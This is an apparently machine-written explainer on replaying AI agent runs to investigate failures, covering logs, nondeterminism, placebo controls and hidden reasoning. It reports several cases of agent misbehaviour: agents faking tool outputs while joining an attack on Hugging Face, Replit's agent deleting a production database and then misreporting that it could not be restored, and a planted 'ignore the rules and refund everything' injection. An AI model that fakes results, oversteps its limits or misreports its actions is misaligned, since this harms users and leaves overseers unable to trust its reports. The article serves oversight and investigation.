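# Replaying AI agent runs when the reasoning, the system prompt or the environment is missing

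## What is an agent replay, and what does it need?

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it take actions, such as searching the web, querying a database, editing files or issuing a payment. When an agent does something it should not have done, the people responsible for it usually have some record of the run. They can use that record to run the agent again, which is called a replay. Sometimes they first change one thing, such as a sentence on a web page the agent had read, to see whether it still takes the same action. Developers replay runs to debug them, and investigators do so to find out why an agent acted as it did.

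The record of an agent's run is rarely complete. Model providers often withhold the model's reasoning. Customers who chat with an agent never receive the system prompt, which contains the company's instructions to the agent. Web pages and databases keep changing after the run ends. How much a gap matters depends on the purpose of the replay. A gap that doesn't prevent someone from repeating an action can still invalidate a test of the agent's stated reason for it.

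### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, carries out any actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one input and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the input and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls before the model produces a message for the user. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same loop for the Claude models and states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

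A model's context is everything it receives as input at one step, including much that the user never sees. In Codex, the user's message comes after the tool definitions, general instructions for the model, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and a description of the working directory. OpenAI's server also adds a system message whose content it controls, so even the developer who runs the harness does not write all of the context.

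Many models also write out their reasoning, called raw reasoning or chain of thought, before they answer or act. Codex receives this reasoning as an item containing a short readable summary and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's server can decrypt. The harness adds the item to the history without reading it and sends it back with the next request, so the model can still use its earlier reasoning. When a run grows too long, the harness replaces the history with a shorter list that includes another encrypted item. After that, a full transcript of the chat no longer matches what the model received.

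Who holds the log depends partly on where the tools run. Anthropic distinguishes tools that the operator (the company or developer that deploys the agent) runs in its own code from tools such as web search and page fetching that can run on Anthropic's servers. An operator that runs its own database query can store exactly what came back, but it has only what the provider chooses to return from a search run on the provider's servers.

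### Notation

Write the context at one step as

*c* = (*p*, *h*, *r*)

Here *p* is the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation, together with the tool definitions and anything the provider adds. The visible history *h* contains the user's messages, the agent's replies, its tool calls and the results of those calls. The third part, *r*, is the model's reasoning from earlier steps, in whatever form the harness carries it forward. Given all this, the model draws an action *a* from a probability distribution:

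*a* ~ M(*a* | *c*)

A model draws each action from a probability distribution, so the same context can lead to different actions. Setting the temperature, the usual control on a model's randomness, to zero does not remove this variation in hosted models. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) attributes the remaining variation to rounding in the arithmetic and to how servers batch requests. One run is therefore one draw, and an investigator has to draw many times to estimate how likely an action was.

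The reasoning that the model writes at the current step, before it acts, is not part of *c*. Call it *z*. The model generates it afresh each time, so M(*a* | *c*) already averages over all the reasoning the model might have written:

M(*a* | *c*) = Σ M(*z* | *c*) · M(*a* | *c*, *z*), summed over every possible *z*

If the harness carries that output text forward, it becomes part of *r* at the next step and is an input to everything that follows.

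The last item is the environment state *s*, which is the condition of everything the agent's tools can read or change, such as pages, files and databases. It is outside the context, and the model can access it only through tools. A tool reads *s*, may change it, and returns a result that is added to *h*.

Shah combines the system prompt, tool descriptions and messages into a single state, and *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats everything before an action as one interaction history. That is mathematically simpler, but the split into *p*, *h* and *r* is useful here because different parties hold the pieces.

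### Four things people call replay

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) defines deterministic replay as reconstructing or re-executing a run in a controlled way from recorded states and events. The definition is sound, but it covers procedures with very different requirements, and looser uses of "replay" cover even more.

**Reading the log** means going through the run step by step without executing anything. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls the record a trajectory and says each step should contain the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action it took and what came back. Outsiders lack the full reasoning when the provider returns only a summary, so the paper's claim that trajectories are available for any agent is optimistic. Investigators sometimes do get the raw reasoning. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts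 that included it for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), and the investigators used them to work out why agents had joined an attack on the AI hosting company Hugging Face. Over 7% of the transcripts contained tool outputs that agents had deliberately faked, so even a complete log can mislead.

**Playback of recorded results** reruns the harness without running the model. Each time the harness would call the model or a tool, it receives the logged output instead. SymTrace, a system that Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built for *Repair or Resample?*, compares every new request with the recorded one and stops at a mismatch. Playback alone can expose a bug in the harness, but it cannot explain a choice the model made, because the model never runs. Its main use is to return a run to the point before something went wrong, where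 SymTrace switches to live calls. On 536 failed runs of web tasks, the same failure came back in 80.78% of replays that began with playback, compared with 67.97% of complete reruns.

**Re-execution** sends the logged context to the model and lets it choose again. Shah's basic operation is to resample the action at one step many times, using the same model and context, and count the outcomes. If a support agent issues a refund in 48 of 50 samples, the context made a refund very likely. If it does so in only 3, the refund in the original run was an unlikely outcome, and a search for the one sentence that caused it may find nothing.

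Re-executing a single step needs no live environment, because the earlier tool results are already in *h*. If the run continues past that step, new tool calls will need responses. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, distinguishes a live rerun, in which real tools return current data, from a controlled replay, which uses frozen responses. He warns that a fixed list of responses is not enough, because the agent may make a tool call that it didn't make in the original run.

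**Counterfactual replay** is re-execution with one recorded input changed. Shah allows four changes: forcing a different action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history or swapping the model. The unedited re-execution serves as the control. The result also depends on where the edit is made. In Shah's worked example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and refund everything. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. An investigator who starts from the refund call starts too late, because the agent decided on the refund one step earlier.

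| | System prompt *p* | Visible history *h* | Earlier reasoning *r* | Environment *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the log | Useful if available | Essential | Useful if readable | Not needed |
| Playback | Needed to match requests | Every recorded result | Encrypted copy is enough | Recorded results stand in |
| Re-execution | Exact text | Exact text | Any form the model can take back | Only if the run continues |
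| Counterfactual replay | Exact text, editable if under test | Exact text, including the passage to edit | Readable too, if it may repeat that passage | Needed if the run continues, and the edit may prompt new calls |

### Why not ask the agent?

Asking an agent about its run is easy, but the answer may be false. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a user's production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced new safeguards (Fortune, 2025). The user, Jason Lemkin, wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that Replit had told him the database could not be restored, but he found that the rollback worked.

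Lemkin could check that statement by trying it, but a statement about why a model did something is harder to check because nobody can look up the reason. An investigator can instead remove the supposed reason and see whether the behaviour stops. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B model misread a short function that returns random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The suspected cause was the parameter names, "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the arithmetic did not produce. When the names were changed to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

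The same researchers tested whether a model has special knowledge of what drives its own behaviour. They trained two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, to predict how edits to a prompt would change behaviour. Each was trained on data about itself and on data about the other. For each model, the other's predictions were as accurate as its own. The result may not hold for much larger models, but it gives no reason to trust an agent's account of what drives its behaviour over another model's.

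*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) comes closest to what someone investigating a failed agent would want to do. Open models chose among several candidates and named a fact missing from a rejected candidate's profile. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the fact and asked again. For comparison, Rastogi also asked again with an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same place, and with nothing changed. The unchanged prompt reproduced the original choice all 1,264 times. In one of three experimental designs, the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57). The other two did not reliably show that effect.

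In his strongest result, an irrelevant sentence moved the model's choice more when he added it to the profile the model had complained about than when he added it to one the model had never mentioned. Editing the profile it had complained about can therefore change the outcome whatever the new words mean. Without an irrelevant edit for comparison, a researcher running a counterfactual replay could easily mistake that change for confirmation of the stated reason. Some stated reasons can be refuted without a replay, just by reading the input. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the model said something was missing that the profile contained.

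An agent's stated reason is best treated as a hypothesis, but it is usually a sensible one to test first. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), when models described their choice as a weighing of expected value, edits flipped the decision in the predicted direction in 59% (OpenAI's o3) to 88% (Anthropic's Opus 4.8) of cases. But the models' rationales left out factors that affected their decisions and stressed others that had little influence. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models explained themselves more faithfully, and that prompting with rationales made the explanations look more human but less faithful.

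### The refund case

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. A customer asks a retailer's support agent to take back a $480 coffee machine bought 47 days earlier. The retailer's policy allows refunds within 30 days and sends later requests to a member of staff. The agent looks up the order, fetches the retailer's public returns page and, at a later step, refunds the full amount. When a manager asks why, the agent answers that the returns page allowed it.

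The customer has the chat. The retailer, as operator, has its system prompt and a log of every tool call with its arguments, but its logging software did not keep the text the page returned, and someone has since edited the page. The provider returned the agent's reasoning in encrypted form.

The agent's answer is in effect a claim that some passage *x* on the page, now part of *h*, made the refund likely. We can test this by building a second history *h′*, identical except that *x* is removed, and comparing M(refund | *p*, *h*, *r*) with M(refund | *p*, *h′*, *r*) over many draws. Other possible causes also need to be ruled out. Qian and colleagues describe a support agent that issued a refund when the customer had only asked about a late parcel, and they traced the action to a stored memory of high scores for earlier refunds. A line in the retailer's own system prompt could also have caused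 the refund, with the agent citing the returns page only as a plausible justification.

The missing instructions are a gap in *p*. The customer has none of *p*, while the retailer has the part it wrote but may not have what the provider added. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep system documentation, activity logs and information about tools, and give them to investigators on request. According to the paper, public incident databases rely on voluntary reports and usually also lack an agent's chain of thought.

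The changed page is a gap in *s*, and it affects the context only because the retailer didn't store the page's text as a recorded result. If it had, *h* would be intact and later edits to the page would not affect re-executing the refund decision. Such gaps in *h* occur in practice. Khatchadourian reports that his own software left the lists of tool outputs empty when it rewrote the logs of some runs.

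The encrypted reasoning is a gap in *r*. If the provider still accepts the block, the retailer can send it back unread, and that may be enough to reproduce the refund. Testing the agent's explanation is harder because the agent read the page before it issued the refund, so its reasoning may already include a statement that the page permits one. The retailer can delete *x* from the history but cannot find or delete that statement, so the agent could still issue the refund after the edit even if the page caused the original one.

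## When is a replay faithful enough to trust?

Suppose the retailer in the refund case had kept everything, including the text of the returns page, the whole system prompt and a usable copy of the model's reasoning. It sends the logged context back to the same model, but this time the model passes the request to staff instead of issuing a refund. The replay may be faulty, or the model may issue a refund in this situation only some of the time. To tell which, the retailer has to know how much the agent's actions vary between runs with the same context.

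### Why do identical inputs give different outputs?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software samples one using those probabilities. A higher temperature setting makes the software more likely to pick an improbable token. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable one, so in principle the same context should always give the same output.

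Hosted models break this rule because of rounding, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of a computer evaluating (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A provider's server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chips split up long sums. Other customers' traffic can therefore shift the computed probabilities slightly, which is enough to change the choice of token when two are almost tied.

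The lab rejects a more common explanation, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. It repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got identical results. In the main experiment of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times on standard serving software and got 80 different completions. After it rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 completions were the same. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for serving models. This option helps investigators who run an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on their own machines, but users of a hosted model can't control the batches.

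Investigators can't set the temperature to zero on recent Claude models. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 5, Haiku 5.5 and the models that followed them reject any request with a non-default temperature. From version 2026-10-21 of Anthropic's programming interface (API), every model rejects requests that set the temperature at all. An operator that ran an older model at a temperature of 0.2 would have to replay it through an earlier API version.

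This restriction matters less than it seems to, because the original run on such a model also used the default temperature. Lowering it for the replay would have changed the agent under test. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of its tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero.

### How much do agents vary?

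Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. They repeated every configuration ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. The difference between a configuration's best and worst overall scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation.

Results on individual tasks were much less stable than those totals. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. So for more than a third of the tasks, the agent succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

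The runs usually split within the first 1% of their length. In one case, Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Qwen3-32B twice at temperature zero on the same bug, and the first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole folder and solved the task. Re-executing one step from its logged context avoids most of this divergence, because the log holds everything before that step constant.

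An investigator also has to decide what counts as the same action. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order (average similarity 0.87 out of 1), but agreed less on what they passed to those tools (0.69). Their final messages matched word for word in under 5% of comparisons. Differences in what the agents passed to the tools did not predict failure in these tasks, since many were only different spellings or date formats. But a refund amount is also something the agent passes to a tool, so the retailer should decide before its first replay whether a refund of $400 counts as a repeat of a refund of $480.

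*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) reports the same kind of variation in clinical agents that place medical orders. When the researchers switched from nearly greedy decoding, which almost always picks the most likely token, to ordinary sampling, the rate at which pairs of runs diverged rose from 0.08 to 0.29 for a Qwen model and from 0.33 to 0.78 for a Llama model. If we only counted missing actions, we would mistake some parsing failures for different decisions. In each of three groups of five runs, the agent placed a referral four times and tried to the fifth time, but the software could not parse its request.

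Tight control of the set-up makes replays much more consistent. *ContractBench* (2026) used a simulated clock, fixed the random numbers in the environment and set the temperature to zero. Every repeated run then gave the same result in 86.6% of 733 model-task pairings. Most of the remaining variation came from eight tasks that depended on timing. How much a replay varies therefore depends on the model, task and settings, so an investigator can't take the figure from someone else's benchmark.

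### What if the provider has retired the model?

Re-executing a run requires the original model, and providers regularly withdraw models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as retired on November 30, 2026, after two months' notice, and Opus 4.5 as due to retire on January 22, 2027. Requests to a retired model return an error. If the retailer's agent ran on Sonnet 4.5 in September and the customer's complaint reached a manager in December, the retailer could no longer re-execute the refund decision through Anthropic's API, no matter how good its log was.

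Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud service set their own retirement dates, so the model may remain available there for a while. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the model's learned parameters) and hopes to make past models available again, but it acknowledges that researchers lose access in the meantime. Replaying the run on the recommended replacement shows what a different model would do with the same context. This helps in deciding whether the new agent is safe to deploy, but it can't replace an unedited control run on the old model. An operator that suspects a serious failure should run its replays before the retirement date, even if the rest of the investigation will take longer.

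Hosted models may also change while their names stay the same. An open-weight model is safer in this respect because the investigator can keep a copy.

### Exact and distributional replay

Most replays vary, so the kind of agreement an investigator looks for matters. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, distinguish exact replay, which repeats the original continuation bit for bit, from distributional replay, which produces each possible action as often as the original situation would have. Any single attempt at a distributional replay may differ from the original.

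Whether an investigator needs exact replay or only distributional agreement depends on the question. To answer directly whether this particular refund would still have happened without the passage on the returns page, the investigator needs exact replay, holding all the randomness fixed and changing only the passage. Distributional agreement is enough to tell whether the passage made a refund more likely, provided the investigator samples many runs with and without it.

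Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers should measure the agreement they rely on and report it in what they call a replay certificate. For exact replay, agreement is the share of restored runs that match a separately executed reference run with an unedited history. For distributional replay, the investigator picks a measure, such as the refund rate, and fixes in advance how far the restored and live runs may differ on it. The investigator then has to show, over many repetitions, that the difference stays within that margin. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also ask for evidence that the check could have detected a difference.

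None of the replay methods in the researchers' literature survey reports how often replayed actions match the originals. Causal Agent Replay proposes measuring this but gives no number. The survey was informal because it started from the researchers' own reading list and two language models did the coding from summaries.

Exact replay may be unavailable for hosted models. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent byte-identical requests to a hosted model at a temperature of 1.0, each time with the same seed (the starting value for the random numbers). None of the four repeated calls they could compare returned the original completion, while a model they served themselves reproduced all 34 calls. Four calls is a small sample, and the provider or an intermediary may have silently ignored the seed. Shah also found that a local model with a fixed seed replayed exactly when it processed one request at a time.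 The retailer's model is hosted, so the realistic goal is distributional agreement.

### The snapshot experiment

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also showed how a replay can look exact and still be wrong. They wrote their own software to save and restore the state of AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment for testing agents. A fixed script made the tool calls instead of a language model, so only the environment and the restoring software could cause differences. The tools failed at random, 5% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other, and the script retried failed calls.

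The researchers saved runs at 24 states, covering six subject areas, two task lengths and two positions within the run. They let the live run continue from each state, then restored five copies of the saved state and let those continue too. Each restored copy had the same hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data) as the original snapshot. In all 24 states, the five copies also behaved identically to one another. But they differed from the live run in 9 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 states at the 20% rate.

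The fault was in the random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. A random-number generator produces a fixed sequence from its seed, and the live run had already used part of that sequence by the time of the snapshot. The snapshot did not record the run's position in the sequence, so all five restored copies had the right seed but started from the beginning. They met the same tool failures as one another, but different ones from the live run. The researchers calculated that unrelated random sequences would have produced a mismatch in about 45% of states at the lower rate and 84% at the higher. The restored copies mismatched in 38% and 83%, so using the right seed barely helped.

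To fix this, Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the generator's position along with the snapshot and restored it before each continuation. Every restored run then matched the live one.

| Comparison | States that differed, 5% tool failures | States that differed, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh runs with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
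| Restored snapshot against live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Five restored copies against one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored snapshot with generator position, against live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Comparing the copies with one another could not have exposed the fault, because they all shared it. Checking only the final result would also have missed it, because the script retried until its calls succeeded, so every continuation of a given state ended with the same grade. With a language model, though, an extra failed call would enter its context and could change what it does next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure how often that happens, so the experiment shows that a convincing check can fail but not how much such failures distort replays of real agents.

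They found a second silent fault in AppWorld, another simulated environment. They restored its databases by copying files back, but the software kept using the versions it held in memory. It raised no error, and they discovered the problem only by comparing the restored state with the original.

### Replaying the original action as a placebo

Even when the environment is restored perfectly, a rerun may succeed where the original failed simply because the agent gets another chance. Canale and Soulis (2026) measured the size of this effect in *ReplayRCA*. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer and collected the runs in which agents failed. Thirteen frontier models then read each failed run, named one step and proposed a different action for it.

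To score a proposal, the software repeats every recorded action up to the chosen step and checks that each tool result comes back byte for byte. It then carries out the new action, and the original agent continues on its own, five times over. The placebo follows the same procedure at the same step, but with the agent's own original action in place of the new one. The score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is a subtraction:

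causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

To keep only failures that looked stable, the researchers replayed each agent's original action at its first irreversible step, such as a refund or an e-mail, and dropped any failure that became a success in more than 20% of replays. The remaining 62 succeeded in only 3.5% of those replays on average. But when the researchers replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step of the same runs, 27.7% of continuations succeeded, so someone who changed nothing would have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the failures. Replaying the original action therefore serves as a placebo. After the researchers subtracted the placebo's success rate, changing nothing scored −0.6 points and the best model, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3. None of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant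 after correction for multiple comparisons, so their order means little, but the case for a placebo doesn't depend on that order.

The chance of recovery also depends on where the replay begins, so the control has to start from the same step as the edit. In one run, the only fault the automatic check found was a missing or incomplete e-mail to the customer. When replays began by sending the original e-mail, 1 of 5 succeeded. When they began one step earlier, with the original refund, the agent could write a new e-mail, and 3 of 5 succeeded. One model proposed changing that refund, and none of the five continuations from that change succeeded. The change lowered the success rate by 60 percentage points compared with the control that started at the refund, but it would have seemed to lower it by only 20 compared with the control that started at the e-mail.

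This placebo keeps the original action fixed and lets only the later steps vary, so it is suited to testing whether a change would have rescued the run. Finding out why an agent chose an action requires an unedited control that lets the model make that choice again.

### Which step should an investigator replay?

Shah's Causal Agent Replay measures how much an outcome depended on one step by redrawing the action there, that is, by letting the model choose it again. If the agent then continues, every later step is redrawn too, which can make an early step seem more important than it was. Suppose the support agent greets the customer, looks up the order, decides to refund and calls the refund tool. Redrawing the greeting may prevent the refund in many replays, but only because the agent gets to make the refund decision again two steps later. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which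 redrawing has an effect whose confidence interval excludes zero. He calls this the point of commitment because the agent no longer changes course after it.

The rule can mislead when two steps cause a failure together. Shah built an artificial example in which the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. A redrawn step goes wrong 30% of the time, so redrawing both leaves a bad outcome in 9% of runs (0.3 × 0.3), a drop of 91 points from certain failure. Redrawing only one while the other stays wrong gives a drop of 70 points. Adding the drops for the two steps would give 140 points, more than the 91 from redrawing both. Shah uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a step's contribution over many combinations of kept and redrawn steps. This method gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step about zero.

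These tests used small artificial models, none of them language models, in which Shah had planted the causes himself. They show that the arithmetic recovers a known answer, but how well it works on real agents is still unknown. Canale and Soulis add that a change can fix a run at a step other than the one where the problem began. If an agent skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, correcting either step can fix the run.

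### A worked test

In the example of the retailer with the complete log, the agent says it refunded the coffee machine because of a passage on the returns page. If nothing else in the context repeats that passage, the retailer can test this explanation by running two sets of 20 replays from just before the refund, one with the context unedited and one with the passage removed. Each replay stops as soon as the model requests an action, so no money moves. The retailer alternates between the two sets so that any change in the hosted model affects both alike.

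| | Refund | Another action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited control | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Passage removed | 6 | 14 | 20 |

If the passage made no difference, the 20 refunds would be scattered at random over the 40 replays. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*:

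*p* = 2 × Σ C(20, *k*)² / C(40, 20), summed over *k* = 14 to 20, which is about 0.026

This result would be unlikely if the passage had no effect. The best estimate is that removing it lowers the refund rate by 40 percentage points, though the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 62 points. With half as many replays and the same proportions (7 of 10 against 3 of 10), *p* would be about 0.18, and the retailer could conclude very little.

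The agent issued a refund in 70% of the unedited replays and in 6 of the 20 edited ones (30%). Without the unedited replays as a control, the retailer would know only that the agent issued a refund in the original run, and might read the result as a fall from 100% to 30%. It also couldn't rule out that the unedited rate was 30% too, in which case removing the passage would have had no effect.

Even without exact replay, the two rates can be used to estimate how likely it is that the original refund depended on the passage. If the estimates are accurate, about 70 of every 100 runs in the original situation would end in a refund, and 30 would if the passage were removed. At most 30 of the 70 refunds would therefore have happened anyway, and at least 40 depended on the passage. The chance that the logged refund depended on it is then at least 40 in 70, or 57%. It could be as high as 100%, and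 the two rates alone aren't enough to narrow that range.

Removing a passage also makes the page shorter and disturbs the text around it. Rastogi's experiments with irrelevant sentences showed that an edit can shift a choice regardless of its meaning, so it would be worth running a third set of replays with the passage replaced by neutral text of the same length. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four kinds of edit to an agent's history: replacing a passage with neutral text, correcting an error, inserting an error, and attributing the same words to a different source. In experiments they cite, models corrected a false statement more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points, when researchers moved it from the model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or a memory. The retailer should therefore keep any replacement text inside the page's result rather than paste it into a new message.

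### Why is one logged action weak evidence?

Matching the logged outcome is weak evidence that a replay is faithful, because the log records only one attempt. That attempt ended in a refund, which is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any underlying refund rate from 2.5% to 100%. The 14 refunds in 20 unedited replays are compatible with that record, but 2 in 20 or 20 in 20 would also be compatible with it.

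Investigations also start with runs that went wrong, so rare behaviour is more common in them than in ordinary use. If an agent wrongly refunds 2% of late requests and handles 1,000 of them, it makes about 20 wrong refunds, any of which a manager may ask about. A perfectly faithful replay would repeat that refund about once in 50 attempts. A faulty replay might repeat it more often. If the retailer accidentally left out the line of its system prompt that limits refunds to 30 days, the agent might refund every time, and the replay would match the log because of that omission.

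Canale and Soulis ran into the first of these problems when they looked for stable failures in a stronger agent. In 210 first attempts by Qwen 3.8 Flash, they found only three failures that the agent repeated in at least one of two further tries. When they replayed those three runs with the original action, the agent succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time, so even two or three recorded failures were a poor guide to what the agent usually did.

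More comparisons help, and the log may already contain some. The retailer can rerun each earlier step from its own logged context and check whether the recorded tool call is a common choice. Returning to the log at every step is important. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp instead let replays continue with live calls, 52 of 56 regenerated calls no longer corresponded to a recorded one, which left about one usable comparison per run.

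The retailer can also test its replay method on new cases. It can set up a copy of the agent with test orders, run it live many times from the same starting point, replay the logs and compare the live and replayed refund rates. This takes far more runs than the worked test, because it is harder to show that two rates are nearly equal than to show that they differ. If the true refund rate is 70% for both live runs and replays, the retailer would need about 360 of each, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of showing that the rates agree to within 10 points. For a margin of 20 points, it would need about 90 of each.

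## What do model providers return in place of the raw reasoning?

The retailer's test in the coffee machine case depended on a usable copy of the model's reasoning. Operators of hosted models rarely have one they can read, because the provider usually returns an encrypted block, sometimes with a summary that another model wrote.

OpenAI began withholding raw reasoning in September 2024 with o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. ChatGPT users saw a summary of o1's reasoning, while developers using the API got no reasoning text. In February 2025, Anthropic returned Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning almost in full. Three months later it switched to summaries for Claude 4, though customers could ask its sales team for the full text. According to Anthropic's current documentation, no display setting returns the full text.

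### Claude

A Claude model returns its reasoning in a separate block before the answer or tool call. The block has a text field and a signature, which holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. A display setting that the operator can choose with each request determines what appears in the text field.

If the operator sets the display option to "summarized", the field holds a summary written by a different model from the one running the agent. The agent's model never receives this summary, so its wording can't have influenced what the agent did next. If the operator chooses "omitted", the field is empty. Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return summaries by default, while Opus 4.7 and later models return no text by default. An operator that moved its agent from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 without ever setting the display option would have stopped logging summaries without seeing an error.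 Anthropic says the main benefit of omitting the text is that the answer starts to arrive sooner, and it charges for the full reasoning either way.

Some recent Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls for whoever is watching the agent. For example, a model might write that it has found the cause of a bug and is about to edit a file. Anthropic returns these updates in the same kind of block as reasoning. A third display setting, "updates", shows the progress updates and hides the reasoning. The "summarized" setting shows both without distinguishing them, so an investigator could mistake a progress update for the model's private reasoning.

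When Anthropic redacts part of the reasoning for safety, the API returns a redacted block of encrypted data with no readable text. Anthropic warns that a harness can lose these blocks if it keeps only those labelled as ordinary thinking. If that happened in the original run, the redacted blocks are missing from the log, but they were also missing from the model's context at later steps.

Asking the agent to write out its reasoning in its reply may not help, because several recent Claude models can refuse such a request. The API labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction".

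### OpenAI's models

OpenAI's models return no readable reasoning unless the operator asks for a summary, and for the latest models the operator may first have to verify their organisation. OpenAI's current guide to reasoning models describes two ways to carry reasoning from one request to the next, and they leave different traces in the log.

By default, OpenAI stores each response, and the operator continues the conversation by sending that response's ID. The reasoning stays on OpenAI's servers, so the operator's log may contain only the ID and any summary. In stateless use, the operator keeps the history itself, because it either turned storage off or has an agreement that OpenAI will retain no data. Each response then includes an encrypted reasoning item, which the operator sends back with its next request.

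OpenAI changed this rule recently. According to its June 2026 guide, *Reasoning models*, stateless operators would get encrypted items only if they asked for them. An operator that didn't ask has a log from that period with no reasoning in any form. This may not harm a replay. The operator had no reasoning to send back, so the model chose each later action without its earlier reasoning, and a replay without that reasoning gives the model the same context.

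When Codex compacts a long history, the encrypted item in the shorter version can replace messages and tool results as well as reasoning. The retailer might have the full text of the returns page in its own log and still be unable to tell whether the compacted version kept the passage about refunds. OpenAI keeps no compaction data on its servers for stateless requests, so the operator must save the item.

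### Gemini and open-weight models

Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, describes a similar arrangement in which the API returns reasoning as "thought steps". Each step has a signature, which is an encrypted representation of the model's reasoning, and may have a summary. Summaries are off by default. Even when an operator turns them on, a step may lack one because the model reasoned very little or the thought was an image. Google advises developers to read the summaries to understand failures, although a summary may omit the reasoning that led to the failure.

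Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* compares the signature to a "save state" that lets the model resume its reasoning after a tool has run. The older of Google's two APIs attaches the signature to the tool call or to part of the answer. Logging software that saves only the answer's text and the tool's arguments will lose the signature.

Open-weight models produce their reasoning as ordinary text, so an operator that runs one can log all of it. Companies that host open models can also return it, as Fireworks AI does in a plain-text field called "reasoning_content". If the retailer's agent had run on such a model, the retailer could have searched the reasoning for statements that the returns page allowed the refund, and deleted any it found along with the passage on the page.

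| Provider and setting | Readable text in the log | Encrypted copy in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "summarized" | Summary by another model | Yes, in the signature |
| Anthropic, "omitted" (default on recent models) | None | Yes, in the signature |
| Anthropic, "updates" | Progress updates only | Yes, in the signature |
| Anthropic, redacted block | None | Yes |
| OpenAI, stored responses | Summary if requested | Not needed, because OpenAI keeps the reasoning under the response's ID |
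| OpenAI, stateless use | Summary if requested | Yes by default, but in June 2026 only on request |
| OpenAI, after compaction in Codex | None from the compaction item | Yes, covering part of the history too |
| Google | Summary if requested | Yes, in the signature |
| Open-weight model | All of the reasoning | Not needed |

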